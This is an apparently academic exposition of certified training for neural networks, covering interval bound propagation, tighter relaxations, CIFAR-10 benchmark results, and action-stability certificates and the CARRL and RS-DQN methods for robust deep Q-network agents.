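The three-action network from the previous section can serve as a classifier whose correct label is A. At the centre of the ball, A leads B by 1.5 and C by 1.75, so the ordinary loss is $\log(1 + e^{-1.5} + e^{-1.75}) \approx 0.33$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, interval bounds on these differences guarantee leads of 1.3 and 0.85, which gives an upper bound of 0.53 on the loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.35$, the upper bound is 1.71, although the highest loss that any input in that ball causes is 0.80. The remaining 0.91 comes from slack in the interval bounds. Training on the upper bound reduces both the highest actual loss and the slack.

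Output C is $3.5\,h_2$, and $h_2$ is 0.5 at the centre, so lowering the weight of 3.5 by a small amount $\Delta$ raises A's lead over C by $0.5\Delta$ there. The guaranteed lead at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ rises by $0.7\Delta$, because the bound uses the upper limit of $h_2$. Training on the worst-case loss therefore puts extra pressure on weights attached to neurons with wide intervals. If the weight falls to 3, the radius that intervals can certify grows from 0.194 to 0.25, and the true radius grows from 0.35 to 0.5. Images whose correct label is C push the weight up instead, which is one reason certified training reduces ordinary accuracy.

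In practice, networks adapt surprisingly well to the bounds used in training. After IBP training on MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, interval bounds alone verified that 91.79 percent of test images were classified correctly and robustly, while an exact solver verified 91.95 percent. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 31.56 and 32.04 percent at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, but the gap was wider at $2/255$, with 44.12 percent for interval bounds and 50.02 percent for the solver. IBP training was also fast. With a small network, one pass through the MNIST training images took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for a method based on linear relaxation.

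However, the loss in accuracy can be severe. Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on downscaled images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with $\varepsilon = 1/255$. The network was provably correct on 6.13 percent of test images, far more than the 0.1 percent expected from always guessing the same class. But its accuracy on unperturbed images was 16 percent, compared with 51 percent for the same network with ordinary training.

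### Raising the radius gradually

The IBP loss does not work if training uses the full radius from the start. Gowal and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a target of $\varepsilon = 0.4$, and no network classified more than 11.35 percent of the test images correctly. A network that always answers "one" would also score 11.35 percent, so these networks had probably collapsed to a constant output.

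In an untrained network, IBP's intervals can grow much faster than the signal. If each neuron adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 and random signs, the terms partly cancel and the signal stays about the same size from layer to layer. The interval radius has no such cancellation, so IBP multiplies it by $100 \times 0.1 = 10$. ReLU then cuts off the negative half, which leaves a factor of roughly 5 per layer, or about 3,000 over five layers. The worst-case logits then depend almost entirely on the width of the intervals rather than on the image, and the easiest way to lower the loss is to shrink the weights until every image gives the same output.

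The solution is to start with $\varepsilon = 0$, where the worst-case and ordinary logits coincide, and raise it slowly while the network adapts. For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps, using the ordinary loss for the first 5,000 and raising $\varepsilon$ linearly over the next 50,000. As $\varepsilon$ rose, they lowered $\kappa$ from 1 to either 0.5 or 0, whichever gave the better result. The final training radius was 10 percent larger than the one they wanted to certify, because this made the certificates generalize better to new images.

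Later work shortened the schedule. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) recount in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that Shi and colleagues introduced smaller starting weights to prevent the early explosion of the intervals, along with normalization layers and an extra loss term that steadies the first phase. Many researchers then stopped changing $\kappa$ during training and used only the robust loss. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for instance, gives the robust loss a weight of 1. But when Kaulen and colleagues tuned the schedules automatically, they found that shifting gradually from ordinary to robust loss was crucial for the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy, with both IBP and CROWN-IBP.

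Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP addresses the same early problem by combining interval bounds on the hidden neurons with one backward substitution. A second weight, $\beta$, mixes the resulting bounds with plain interval bounds. Training starts with the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds, which are more informative while the intervals are still wide, and moves to plain intervals as $\varepsilon$ grows. Xu and colleagues later reduced the computation by bounding the loss itself, which avoids a separate calculation for each class. In tuning experiments by Kaulen and colleagues, the final weight on the tighter bounds had to be close to zero at $8/255$, but keeping some of that weight worked better at $2/255$.

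### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Discarding the tighter bounds halfway through training seems odd. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small networks with several kinds of bound, certifying each network with the kind used to train it. They measured each kind's tightness as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against $\varepsilon$ for an ordinarily trained MNIST network.

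| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy, MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory |

DeepZ uses the same pair of parallel lines as Fast-Lin. The hBox method comes from DiffAI and uses intervals for unstable ReLUs but exact formulas for stable ones. It is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so any weights that IBP can certify, hBox can certify too. With perfect optimization, training with hBox could therefore never end up worse. The fact that it did means that gradient descent failed to find the good weights. (The pattern has exceptions: on one of the two networks trained on pictures of clothing, CROWN-IBP bounds beat intervals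 by 41.1 to 40.4 percent.)

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss, one of which is discontinuity. Suppose the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$, where the input $x$ ranges from $-1$ to 1 and $w$ is a weight between $-1$ and 1. The true minimum is always 1. If $w$ is zero or less, CROWN's smallest-area rule picks the flat lower line, and the bound is 1. If $w$ is slightly above zero, it picks the line with slope 1, and the bound is $w$, which is close to 0. A tiny change in the weight thus makes the bound drop by 1, and the gradient just before the drop does not reflect it. In a large network such a jump can occur at every unstable neuron, whereas interval bounds change continuously with the weights.

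The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If all the first-layer weights move a distance $\delta$ along a fixed direction, interval bounds are piecewise linear in $\delta$. The upper line of a linear relaxation has slope $u/(u-l)$, where $u$ and $l$ both depend on $\delta$, and later layers multiply and add such fractions. The result is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most $6M^2$ in a network with two hidden layers of $M$ neurons, or 60,000 for $M = 100$. The actual function may be simpler, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

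The table fits this explanation but does not prove it, since the methods differ in many ways at once. A controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers made IBP looser by widening every interval before each ReLU. They then made other versions that widened the intervals by less, and so were strictly tighter, but whose bounds jumped as the weights changed. At one level of widening, the continuous version certified 80.0 percent of MNIST images. A version with few jumps certified slightly more, 81.8 percent, as its tightness would suggest, but the version with the most jumps certified only 57.0 percent. When the widening was very small, and the jumps with it, all versions certified about 86 percent. Discontinuity can therefore outweigh tightness, though the experiment does not show how much of the original gap it explains.

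The tighter bounds were difficult to fix. If CROWN always uses the lower line with slope 1, the jump in the example disappears, but a new one appears where a neuron becomes inactive. Removing both jumps makes the bounds much looser. Training with either version produced worse networks than training with the original CROWN, and none of the modifications that Jovanović and colleagues tried beat IBP.

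### Training on part of the ball

Plain IBP has a different weakness. The network must use much of its capacity to make intervals tight over the whole ball. Newer methods relax this requirement during training. SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, first runs an attack to find a harmful input. It then computes interval bounds only for a small box of radius $\tau < \varepsilon$ around that input, shifting the box's centre where necessary to keep the box inside the ball.

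In the three-class example with $\varepsilon = 0.35$, the attack finds the input $(1.35, 0.15)$. For $\tau = 0.07$, the centre moves to $(1.28, 0.22)$. Interval bounds over the small box give a loss of 0.95, compared with 1.71 for the full ball and a true worst case of 0.80. The gradient then mostly reflects real weakness in the network instead of slack in the bounds.

MTL-IBP, published by De Palma and colleagues in 2024, keeps the full ball but gives its bound a small weight $\alpha$:

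$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The first term is the loss on an attacked image, which never exceeds the true worst-case loss, and the second term is never below it. In the example, $\alpha = 0.05$ gives 0.84. Melis and colleagues replace the first term with a comparison to a teacher, a network that has already been adversarially trained. Their method, AD-CERT, trains the new network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on the originals. On a dataset with 200 classes, reducing $\alpha$ at first improved both ordinary and certified accuracy, but certified accuracy collapsed when $\alpha$ fell below a certain point.

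The SABR, MTL-IBP and AD-CERT losses are not guaranteed to exceed the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates remain valid because a separate verifier checks the finished network over the whole ball. But verification takes more computation because the network has adapted less to simple bounds. For De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network at $2/255$, CROWN alone certified 51.35 percent of CIFAR-10 test images, and exhaustive verification raised this to 63.24 percent. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks at this radius, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. They recommend that the field return to networks that need little computation to verify.

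### Current accuracy on CIFAR-10

The first four rows below come from Kaulen and colleagues, who retuned each method, and the rest come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy, $2/255$ | Certified accuracy, $2/255$ | Ordinary accuracy, $8/255$ | Certified accuracy, $8/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
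| SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

CC-Dist also learns from an adversarially trained teacher, but copies its internal features instead of its output probabilities. SortNet is instead a Lipschitz-bounded network. None of its outputs can change by more than the largest change to any input coordinate, so if the top class's score leads every other by more than $2\varepsilon$, no perturbation of up to $\varepsilon$ per coordinate can change the prediction. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which introduced CC-Dist, calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$.

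At $2/255$, the best certified accuracy has risen by 15 percentage points from the 50.02 percent that Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018. At $8/255$, ReLU networks have gained less than four points over the same period, and a well-tuned version of the 2018 method is within half a point of the best. A difference of half a point means little, because Kaulen and colleagues found that repeating a training run with a different random seed could shift results by about that much. They also showed that scores are inflated by the common practice of choosing training settings based on test-image results, though they followed this practice in their main experiments for comparability.

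Certified methods still perform much worse than uncertified ones. The teacher for AD-CERT at $8/255$ reached 73.55 percent ordinary accuracy, almost 20 points more than its certified student, and withstood AutoAttack on 41.99 percent of images. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), the best uncertified classifier, trained on 300 million artificial images, withstands attacks on 74 percent of CIFAR-10 images. Artificial images also raise the certified accuracy of Lipschitz-bounded networks, in some cases by 8 points, but each further gain requires doubling the data.

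### Labels, fixed data and independent tests

Certified training relies on several features of image classification that reinforcement learning lacks, starting with the correct label $y$. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label is stable under any perturbation, but it is right only a tenth of the time, so its loss is high and its certified accuracy is 10%. A reinforcement-learning agent is not told the correct action for each state. A deep Q-network's training targets come partly from its own estimates, and the action it currently ranks highest may be a bad one. Training that treats this action as the label can make a mistake harder to correct.

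The 50,000 training images also stay the same throughout training, so the network can adapt its bounds to them gradually as $\varepsilon$ rises. A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data, so when certified training changes its actions, it reaches different states, where the bounds may be wide again.

Finally, the test images are independent, so a wrong answer on one has no effect on the next. With 10,000 images, a certified accuracy of 35 percent has a sampling error of only about half a percentage point. In a game, successive screens are nearly identical, so 1,000 certified steps from one episode are much weaker evidence than 1,000 certified images. And if an attacker changes the agent's action at a single uncertified step, the agent may see different screens for the rest of the episode, including some without certificates.

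## What an action-stability certificate guarantees

An action-stability certificate is a proof that a deep Q-network chooses the same action for every input in the perturbation ball around one observation. It applies to one network, one observation and one radius.

### The formal condition

Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest Q-value at observation $s$. For every other action $a$, the verifier computes a number $u_a(s)$ such that

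$$Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*) \;\leq\; u_a(s) \quad \text{for all } \hat s \in B(s)$$

The certificate holds if $u_a(s) \leq 0$ for every $a \neq a^*$, a condition Zhang and colleagues stated in their 2020 paper on altered observations. Here $u_a$ is the negative of the lower bound on the chosen action's lead over $a$. For the three-action network, intervals guaranteed leads of 1.3 and 0.85 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so $u_B = -1.3$ and $u_C = -0.85$, which certifies A. A value of zero allows a tie, so a careful implementation requires $u_a(s) < 0$.

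When the check succeeds, no attack within the ball can affect the reward or the next state at that step, because both depend only on the action and the true state. A failed check does not show that an attack can change the action. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, for example, interval bounds give $u_C = 0.95$ and the check fails, even though A leads C by at least 0.25 throughout the ball.

The certified radius is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the check succeeds. It depends on the verifier as well as the network. In the example, it is 0.194 with intervals and 0.35 with linear bounds. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) used binary search to find it for Atari agents.

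The average radius for Pong over 15 games was 1.075 steps of pixel brightness, but this average doesn't show that every action was safe from one-step changes. If half the observations had a radius of 2.1 steps and the other half 0.05, the average would also be 1.075, and an attacker limited to one step might still be able to change half of the actions.

The action certification rate avoids this problem. It is the share of steps in test episodes at which the verifier certifies the action for a fixed $\varepsilon$. In the invented case above, the rate at $1/255$ would be 50 percent. The rate does not show which steps lack a certificate, and these may be the ones that matter most. It also applies only to the chosen radius. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a Pong agent whose actions were all certified at $1/255$. Under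 attack at $5/255$, the agent lost almost every point, with an average score of −19.75.

### Checking an observation that may already be altered

In a test, researchers know the true observation $s$ and can centre the ball on it. An agent in use has only the observation $\hat s$ that it receives, which an attacker may have altered. The check still works with the ball centred on $\hat s$, because that ball contains $s$ if the attacker changed no coordinate by more than $\varepsilon$. If the agent's action is the same throughout the ball, it is the action the agent would have taken on $s$. Nobody can confirm from $\hat s$ alone that the attacker stayed within $\varepsilon$, so the guarantee rests on that assumption.

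The run-time check is harder to pass than the check around the true observation. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, interval bounds certify A at $(1, 0.5)$. Its lead over C is at least $1.75 - 9 \times 0.15 = 0.40$ everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of that point, so the attacker cannot change the action. But the attacker can show the agent $(1.15, 0.35)$, where A leads C by only 1.0. The lower limit on the lead around that point is $1.0 - 1.35 = -0.35$, so the run-time check fails.

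The ball around the altered observation extends up to $2\varepsilon$ from the true one, so interval bounds would need a certified radius of 0.30 at the true observation to pass whatever the attacker does, but their radius is 0.194. Linear bounds have a radius of 0.35 there, and they also pass at $(1.15, 0.35)$, with a lead of at least 0.25. An attacker who cannot change the action can therefore still cause false alarms when the bounds are loose.

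Some sets of permitted changes are not symmetric. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) describes an attack on a Pong agent that moved the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels. The real ball was therefore level with or above the ball in the image, so the defence had to consider upward shifts.

### Stable actions that are bad

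A Q-network can be stable because it ignores its observations, like the coin-flipper in the three-state environment. If the weights in its last layer are all zero, its outputs are constants, say 3 for "left" and 2 for "right". The upper bound on the Q-value of "right" minus that of "left" is then −1 at every observation and for every $\varepsilon$. The agent always goes left, with an unlimited certified radius and a certification rate of 100 percent.

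Training for robustness can produce agents rather like this. Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents with a penalty that pushes apart the bounds on different actions' Q-values, and they varied the target gap. The table compares their usual gap with a larger one on two Atari games.

| Game and gap | Score without attack | Score at $1/255$ | Score at $3/255$ | Score at $5/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
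| BankHeist, usual | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,348 | 1,182.5 |
| BankHeist, larger | 896 | 896 | 896 | 896 |
| RoadRunner, usual | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| RoadRunner, larger | 4,870 | 4,870 | 4,870 | 4,870 |

Oikarinen and colleagues think that requiring the larger gap was too strict and that the policy collapsed to a simple one. The identical scores suggest that these agents had almost stopped responding to the screen. The collapsed agent is more robust in both games if robustness is judged only by how much of its score an agent keeps under attack.

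A certificate can also hold for a wrong action. For example, a driving agent's network might value "go straight" at about 5 and "brake" at about 2 throughout the ball, when the real returns would be −10 and 3. The verifier would correctly prove that the agent will go straight. The further the network's value for the wrong action is above its values for the others, the easier that action is to certify. Certified accuracy for image classifiers avoids this problem by using correct labels, which a game does not provide. Everett and colleagues add that some wrong actions are much worse than others, whereas classification usually treats all wrong answers alike.

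The certificate also does not prove that an action is safe, because safety depends on the environment and the proof concerns only the network. It does not cover changes in the road's friction or another driver's behaviour, or even every harmless-looking change to the image. For example, brightening the whole screen by two steps takes the image outside a ball of radius $1/255$.

### Unstable actions that do no harm

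An uncertified action is not necessarily a weakness. In Atari Pong, the agent has six actions, but the paddle can only move up, move down or stay where it is, so some of the actions are duplicates. Suppose two duplicates have Q-values of 4.000 and 3.999, and a tiny change to the screen reverses their order. The check correctly fails because the agent's choice can change, even though the paddle does the same thing either way.

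The same is true of different actions that lead to equally good results. Oikarinen and colleagues designed their training penalty to account for this. It multiplies the overlap between two actions' bounds by the difference between their Q-values, so it hardly penalizes overlap between actions of nearly equal value. A verifier can also prove a weaker statement, that the agent's choice will stay within a certain set of actions, which is enough if all the actions in the set are equally good.

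Harmless switches are one reason an agent can do well under attack without any certificates. Zhang and colleagues trained one of their Pong agents using projected gradient descent instead of sound bounds. The agent still averaged 21, the highest possible score, when they attacked every frame at $1/255$, but the verifier could certify none of its actions in 50 episodes. The agent was empirically robust, meaning it withstood the attacks they tried.

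Loose bounds are another likely reason, as with the adversarially trained image classifiers in the previous section. A stronger attack might also have beaten the agent. The two measurements cannot distinguish between these explanations. A certificate would have ruled out a successful stronger attack at the steps it covered, including any attack that nobody has invented yet.

### Unseen observations and the name "certified defense"

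For another Pong agent, trained with sound bounds, Zhang and colleagues certified every action in all 50 test episodes. They noted that this result holds only for the starting conditions they tested. Each game starts at random, and nobody can check every possible start. If the starts are independent draws, finding no uncertified step in 50 episodes means, at 95 percent confidence, that up to about 6 percent of future episodes could still contain one. Certified accuracy has the same limitation, because it covers only a particular set of test images.

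Oikarinen and colleagues reject "certified defense", the usual name for training methods based on sound bounds. They consider it misleading because these methods "cannot provide any certificates on unseen data". They also warn that such terms may sound very convincing to non-experts, who may then rely too heavily on the methods.

The agent can run the check on each new observation as it arrives, because the check needs no correct label and the agent already has the network's weights. Everett and colleagues timed a form of linear relaxation on one desktop processor. For a very small network that balances a pole, choosing an action took 0.68 milliseconds with the bounds and 0.24 without them. For a network with two layers of 64 neurons and 11 actions, it took 1.85 milliseconds with the bounds and 0.30 without them. An Atari network is much larger, but an ordinary graphics processor can compute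 its interval bounds many times during training.

This reply answers the objection for individual decisions. Once the check has succeeded for an observation, the certificate is as good as any from the test episodes. But only an action at a particular observation and radius should be called certified, and the objection still applies to calling the training method or the agent certified. Training doesn't guarantee how often the check will succeed in future, and by the time it fails, the agent is already in the middle of an episode.

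### Acting when the check fails

When a classifier fails the check, a person can classify the image instead, but an agent usually has to act at every step. Lütjens, Everett and How proposed a rule for choosing an action in this situation, called CARRL, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and extended it in the 2020 paper.

CARRL leaves the training of the deep Q-network unchanged. At each step it takes the received observation $\hat s$ and forms the ball of inputs that could be the true one. For each action it computes $Q_l(\hat s, a)$, a lower limit on the Q-value over the whole ball, using Fast-Lin, the linear relaxation with parallel lines. It then takes the action with the highest lower limit:

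$$a_{\text{CARRL}} = \arg\max_a \, Q_l(\hat s, a)$$

Suppose the true observation for the three-action network is $(1, 0.5)$, where A is the best action, and an attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ shows the agent $(1.4, 0.1)$. From this observation and $\varepsilon$ alone, the true $x_1$ could be anywhere between 1.0 and 1.8, and the true $x_2$ anywhere between −0.3 and 0.5. Both hidden neurons are positive throughout this ball, so the linear bounds are exact.

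| Action | Q-value at $(1.4, 0.1)$ | Lower limit | Upper limit | Q-value at $(1, 0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| C | 4.55 | 1.75 | 7.35 | 1.75 |

An ordinary agent takes C, which has the highest value at the altered observation but the lowest at the true one. CARRL takes A, but its precaution can also lead to a worse choice. If the true observation had been $(1.8, -0.3)$, C would have been worth 7.35 and A only 5.1.

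With exact lower bounds, CARRL never takes an action whose value could fall to some level $q$ if another action's value stays above $q$ throughout the ball. Barring ties, it also takes the action certified as stable, because an action with the highest Q-value everywhere in the ball has a minimum at least as high as any other action's. With loose bounds, it may take a different action, because the stable action's bound may be looser than another action's. It would therefore make sense to run the stability check first and use CARRL only when that check fails.

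CARRL provides a different kind of certificate. Let $s_0$ be the true observation, $a^{**}$ the action with the highest Q-value there, and $Q_u$ an upper limit computed in the same way as $Q_l$. Then

$$Q(s_0, a^{**}) - Q(s_0, a_{\text{CARRL}}) \;\leq\; \max_a Q_u(\hat s, a) - Q_l(\hat s, a_{\text{CARRL}})$$

The right-hand side limits how much value the agent gives up by not knowing the true observation. This is what Everett and colleagues mean by "certifiably robust", and they do not claim that the action is correct or that it would stay the same. In the example, the limit is $7.35 - 2.7 = 4.65$, which is loose because it compares C at one corner of the ball with A at another. Bounding the difference C − A directly gives 2.25, the exact worst case.

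Each coordinate can have its own $\varepsilon$, which matters for robots because their inputs include positions, speeds and angles in different units. When sensor noise follows a bell curve, it has no strict limit, so Everett and colleagues suggest setting $\varepsilon$ to two standard deviations, which gives 95 percent confidence for each coordinate. For two independent coordinates together, the confidence is about 91 percent.

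### Collision avoidance, cart-pole and Pong

In the collision-avoidance experiments, a simulated vehicle moved at a constant 1 metre per second and chose among 11 changes of heading, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. It received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Only the observed position of the other moving agent was uncertain. As the attacks grew stronger, the ordinary agent collided more often and earned less.

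CARRL reduced the number of collisions. The average reward rose as the radius it guarded against increased to about 0.1 metres, but fell sharply above about 0.2 metres. At 2 metres, the vehicle avoided the collision by moving away from the other agent, but it never reached its goal and received no reward, even when its observations were unaltered.

The cart-pole task is to keep a pole within 12 degrees of upright on a moving cart, with one point per step, up to 200. The ordinary agent scored 200 with accurate observations but only 105 when an attacker could change each of the four inputs by 0.075, or about 4 degrees for the pole's angle. CARRL with a radius of 0.1 brought the score back to 200. Larger radii again made CARRL too cautious, and its score dropped steeply.

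In the attack on the Pong ball, shifts of at most seven pixels allow only eight possible screens, so CARRL evaluated the network on each one and used the exact minimum for each action. It therefore did not need bounds on the network. Over 50 games per setting, CARRL did best when the shift it allowed for was about as large as the attacker's.

These scores are evidence of empirical robustness, not certified results. In the first two tasks, the attacker used a single gradient step to push the observation towards the action that the ordinary network rated worst. The attack was designed for an agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value, not for CARRL. An attacker who knew CARRL's decision rule could look for observations that make it choose badly, and might do more damage.

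Tighter bounds made little difference in the collision task. Everett and colleagues replaced Fast-Lin with a slower method that solves the whole relaxed problem as a linear program. For radii below 0.1, the two versions chose the same action on more than 99 percent of steps. CARRL's choice depends only on how the lower bounds rank, and they still rank correctly when all of them are too low by a similar amount.

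### A bound on an estimate

CARRL's bounds apply to the network's output, which is only an estimate of the return. To derive their guarantees, Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the optimal Q-function, though they acknowledge that in practice it will not do so exactly. If the network were wrong by at most $\alpha$ everywhere, the bound on the lost value would grow by $2\alpha$ and the chosen action would stay the same, but nobody knows such an $\alpha$ for a typical deep Q-network. Everett and colleagues also suggest that great caution can worsen the estimates by taking the agent into situations unlike those in its training.

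The lower limit would not be a guaranteed return even if the Q-function were perfect. The optimal $Q(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ now and then acting optimally with accurate observations, and an agent that is uncertain about its observations at every step may not achieve that return.

The three-state environment described earlier shows how large the difference can be. In $S_1$, moving on earns 1 and staying earns nothing. In $S_2$ and $S_3$, staying earns 1 and moving on earns nothing. Perfect play is worth 100 from any state, so the right action has a Q-value of 100 and the wrong one $0 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99$. If the observation could stand for any of the three states, both actions have an exact lower bound of 99, and CARRL with a fixed tie-breaking rule takes the same action forever.

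If that action is "stay" and the agent starts in $S_1$, its real return is 0. CARRL's certificate would bound the lost value at $100 - 99 = 1$. This bound holds for a single mistake followed by perfect play, but this agent repeats the mistake at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing 1 each time adds up to 100.

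## Training a certified student network alongside a deep Q-network

CARRL leaves a trained network unchanged and compensates for loose bounds by choosing actions cautiously. Fischer and colleagues instead trained agents so that sound bounds could certify their actions directly. Their method, Robust Student-DQN (RS-DQN), trains two networks side by side: an ordinary deep Q-network that learns the value of each action, and a student network that learns to pick the same actions while keeping its bounds tight. The student plays the game, and the certificates apply only to the student.

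Three of the same researchers, Mirman, Fischer and Vechev, had proposed a forerunner in 2018, in *Distilled Agent DQN for Provable Adversarial Robustness*. According to Zhang and colleagues, both papers treat a DQN's actions as labels and train an imitator with a certified defence built for classifiers. "Distilled" refers to policy distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's behaviour. Researchers had already used it to compress large game-playing networks and to merge several into one.

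### How a robust loss disturbs a Q-network

A Q-network's outputs determine the action and also supply the targets for later training. Using one network and adding the DiffAI loss to its training, with the greedy action as the correct label, would be simpler than training a separate student. But DiffAI's cross-entropy loss suits only the first use, because it depends on how far the labelled action's output exceeds the others, not on the returns that the outputs are supposed to estimate.

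Suppose two actions have true values of 10.0 and 9.9. An accurate Q-network gives the better one a lead of 0.1, for which the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.1}) \approx 0.64$. A lead of 3 would reduce the loss to 0.05, so the robust loss pushes the outputs towards, say, 11.5 and 8.5. The greedy action is still right, but the target for the previous step now contains $0.99 \times 11.5$ instead of $0.99 \times 10$, which is about 1.5 too high. If the robust loss added 1.5 to the top value in every state, the errors would compound to $1.5/(1-0.99) = 150$. In practice the ordinary loss pulls the values back, and the network settles on a compromise that works poorly for both purposes.

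The greedy action is also an unreliable label, especially early in training.

A cruder method, in which an attacker alters half of the frames during training, provides evidence that defences for classifiers transfer badly. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, a DQN trained this way averaged 10.1 in Pong without an attack, compared with 21.0 for an ordinary DQN, and it still lost every point under attack. In Bank Heist it scored 1,126 without an attack and 9.4 with one. The experiment changed the training data without adding a robust loss, so it doesn't test the argument about targets. Later methods successfully trained Q-networks on sound bounds, so the argument doesn't prove that this is impossible.

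### What the student learns from the Q-network

RS-DQN repeats four operations throughout training:

1. The student receives the current screens and takes the action with its highest output, apart from occasional random actions for exploration.
2. The program stores the observation, action, reward and next observation in the replay buffer.
3. The Q-network learns from stored steps in the usual way, with targets computed from its own estimates.
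4. The Q-network's greedy action at a stored observation becomes the label, and the student takes a training step on a robust loss.

With $S(s)$ for the student's outputs and $Z_S(s,\varepsilon)$ for the region that contains all its possible outputs over the perturbation ball, the student's loss has the same form as for image classifiers:

$$L_S = \kappa\,\ell(S(s), a^*) + (1-\kappa)\max_{z \in Z_S(s,\varepsilon)} \ell(z, a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

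This loss changes only the student's weights. In the example above, the student can output 1.5 and −1.5, or 15 and −15, because no training target uses those numbers. The Q-network's values for the actions can stay at 10.0 and 9.9.

The third operation works even though the student collected the experience, because the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ uses the best next action, regardless of which action the agent took next. The student therefore affects the Q-network only through the situations it reaches.

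Letting the student play during training puts its mistakes in the replay buffer, and the Q-network labels what to do after them. If the Q-network played instead, the student would see labels only for situations the Q-network reaches. A small mistake in a real game could then put the student somewhere unfamiliar, where it might make a bigger one. An attacker who tampers with the screens during training also has to fool the student, which is harder to fool than the Q-network. Fischer and colleagues report that their agents withstand strong attacks during training and afterwards.

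The second term of the loss can use projected gradient descent instead of DiffAI. The student then trains on the most harmful input that the attack finds, but nothing in training keeps its bounds tight. Fischer and colleagues tested both versions and found very different scores.

The student can also be a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of threshold tests such as "if the pole leans left, push left". *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced Viper, which trains a tree to imitate a network's policy so that a program can verify the tree. Wherever a ball straddles a threshold, a verifier can follow both branches, and if every route ends in the same action, that action is certified. If the tree has only the test above, a pole leaning 2 degrees to the right has a certified radius of exactly 2 degrees, with no slack from bounding. Trees work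 best on problems with a few meaningful inputs. It would be hard to copy an Atari agent with a tree that tests single pixels, so a neural student can still be the better choice despite its looser bounds.

### Certifying only the advantage branch

Because the state value $V(s)$ in a dueling network cancels when two actions are compared, Fischer and colleagues certify only the advantage branch.

Suppose that over a ball, $V(s)$ lies between 8 and 12, the advantage of "left" between 1.0 and 1.4, and the advantage of "right" between 0.2 and 0.6. $V(s)$ and the average advantage are the same for both actions, so they cancel when the actions are compared. The advantages alone therefore prove that the agent goes left, since 1.0 is more than 0.6. Adding the interval for $V(s)$ to each advantage gives 9.0 to 13.4 for "left" and 8.2 to 12.6 for "right". These intervals overlap, so the proof fails.

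Including $V(s)$ affects training even more. The public DiffAI code computes its worst-case loss from separate limits on each output (see *goals.py*, which defines the training losses). For the advantages in the example, the loss is $\log(1+e^{0.6-1.0}) \approx 0.51$. With $V(s)$ included, it is $\log(1+e^{12.6-9.0}) \approx 3.63$. Most of the training effort would then go into making $V(s)$ less sensitive to the screen, which doesn't protect the choice of action. The student doesn't need $V(s)$ for anything else, since no one uses its outputs to predict returns.

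### The schedule, in the text and in the command

As with image classifiers, training starts in the ordinary way and introduces the bounds gradually. For the first 500,000 frames, the student only learns to copy the Q-network. Between then and frame 4 million, $\varepsilon$ rises from 0 to 1/255 and the weight on the robust loss, $1-\kappa$, rises from 0. According to the paper's text, this weight reaches 1 by the end of training, but the DiffAI setup command in the appendix gives it a final value of 0.5.

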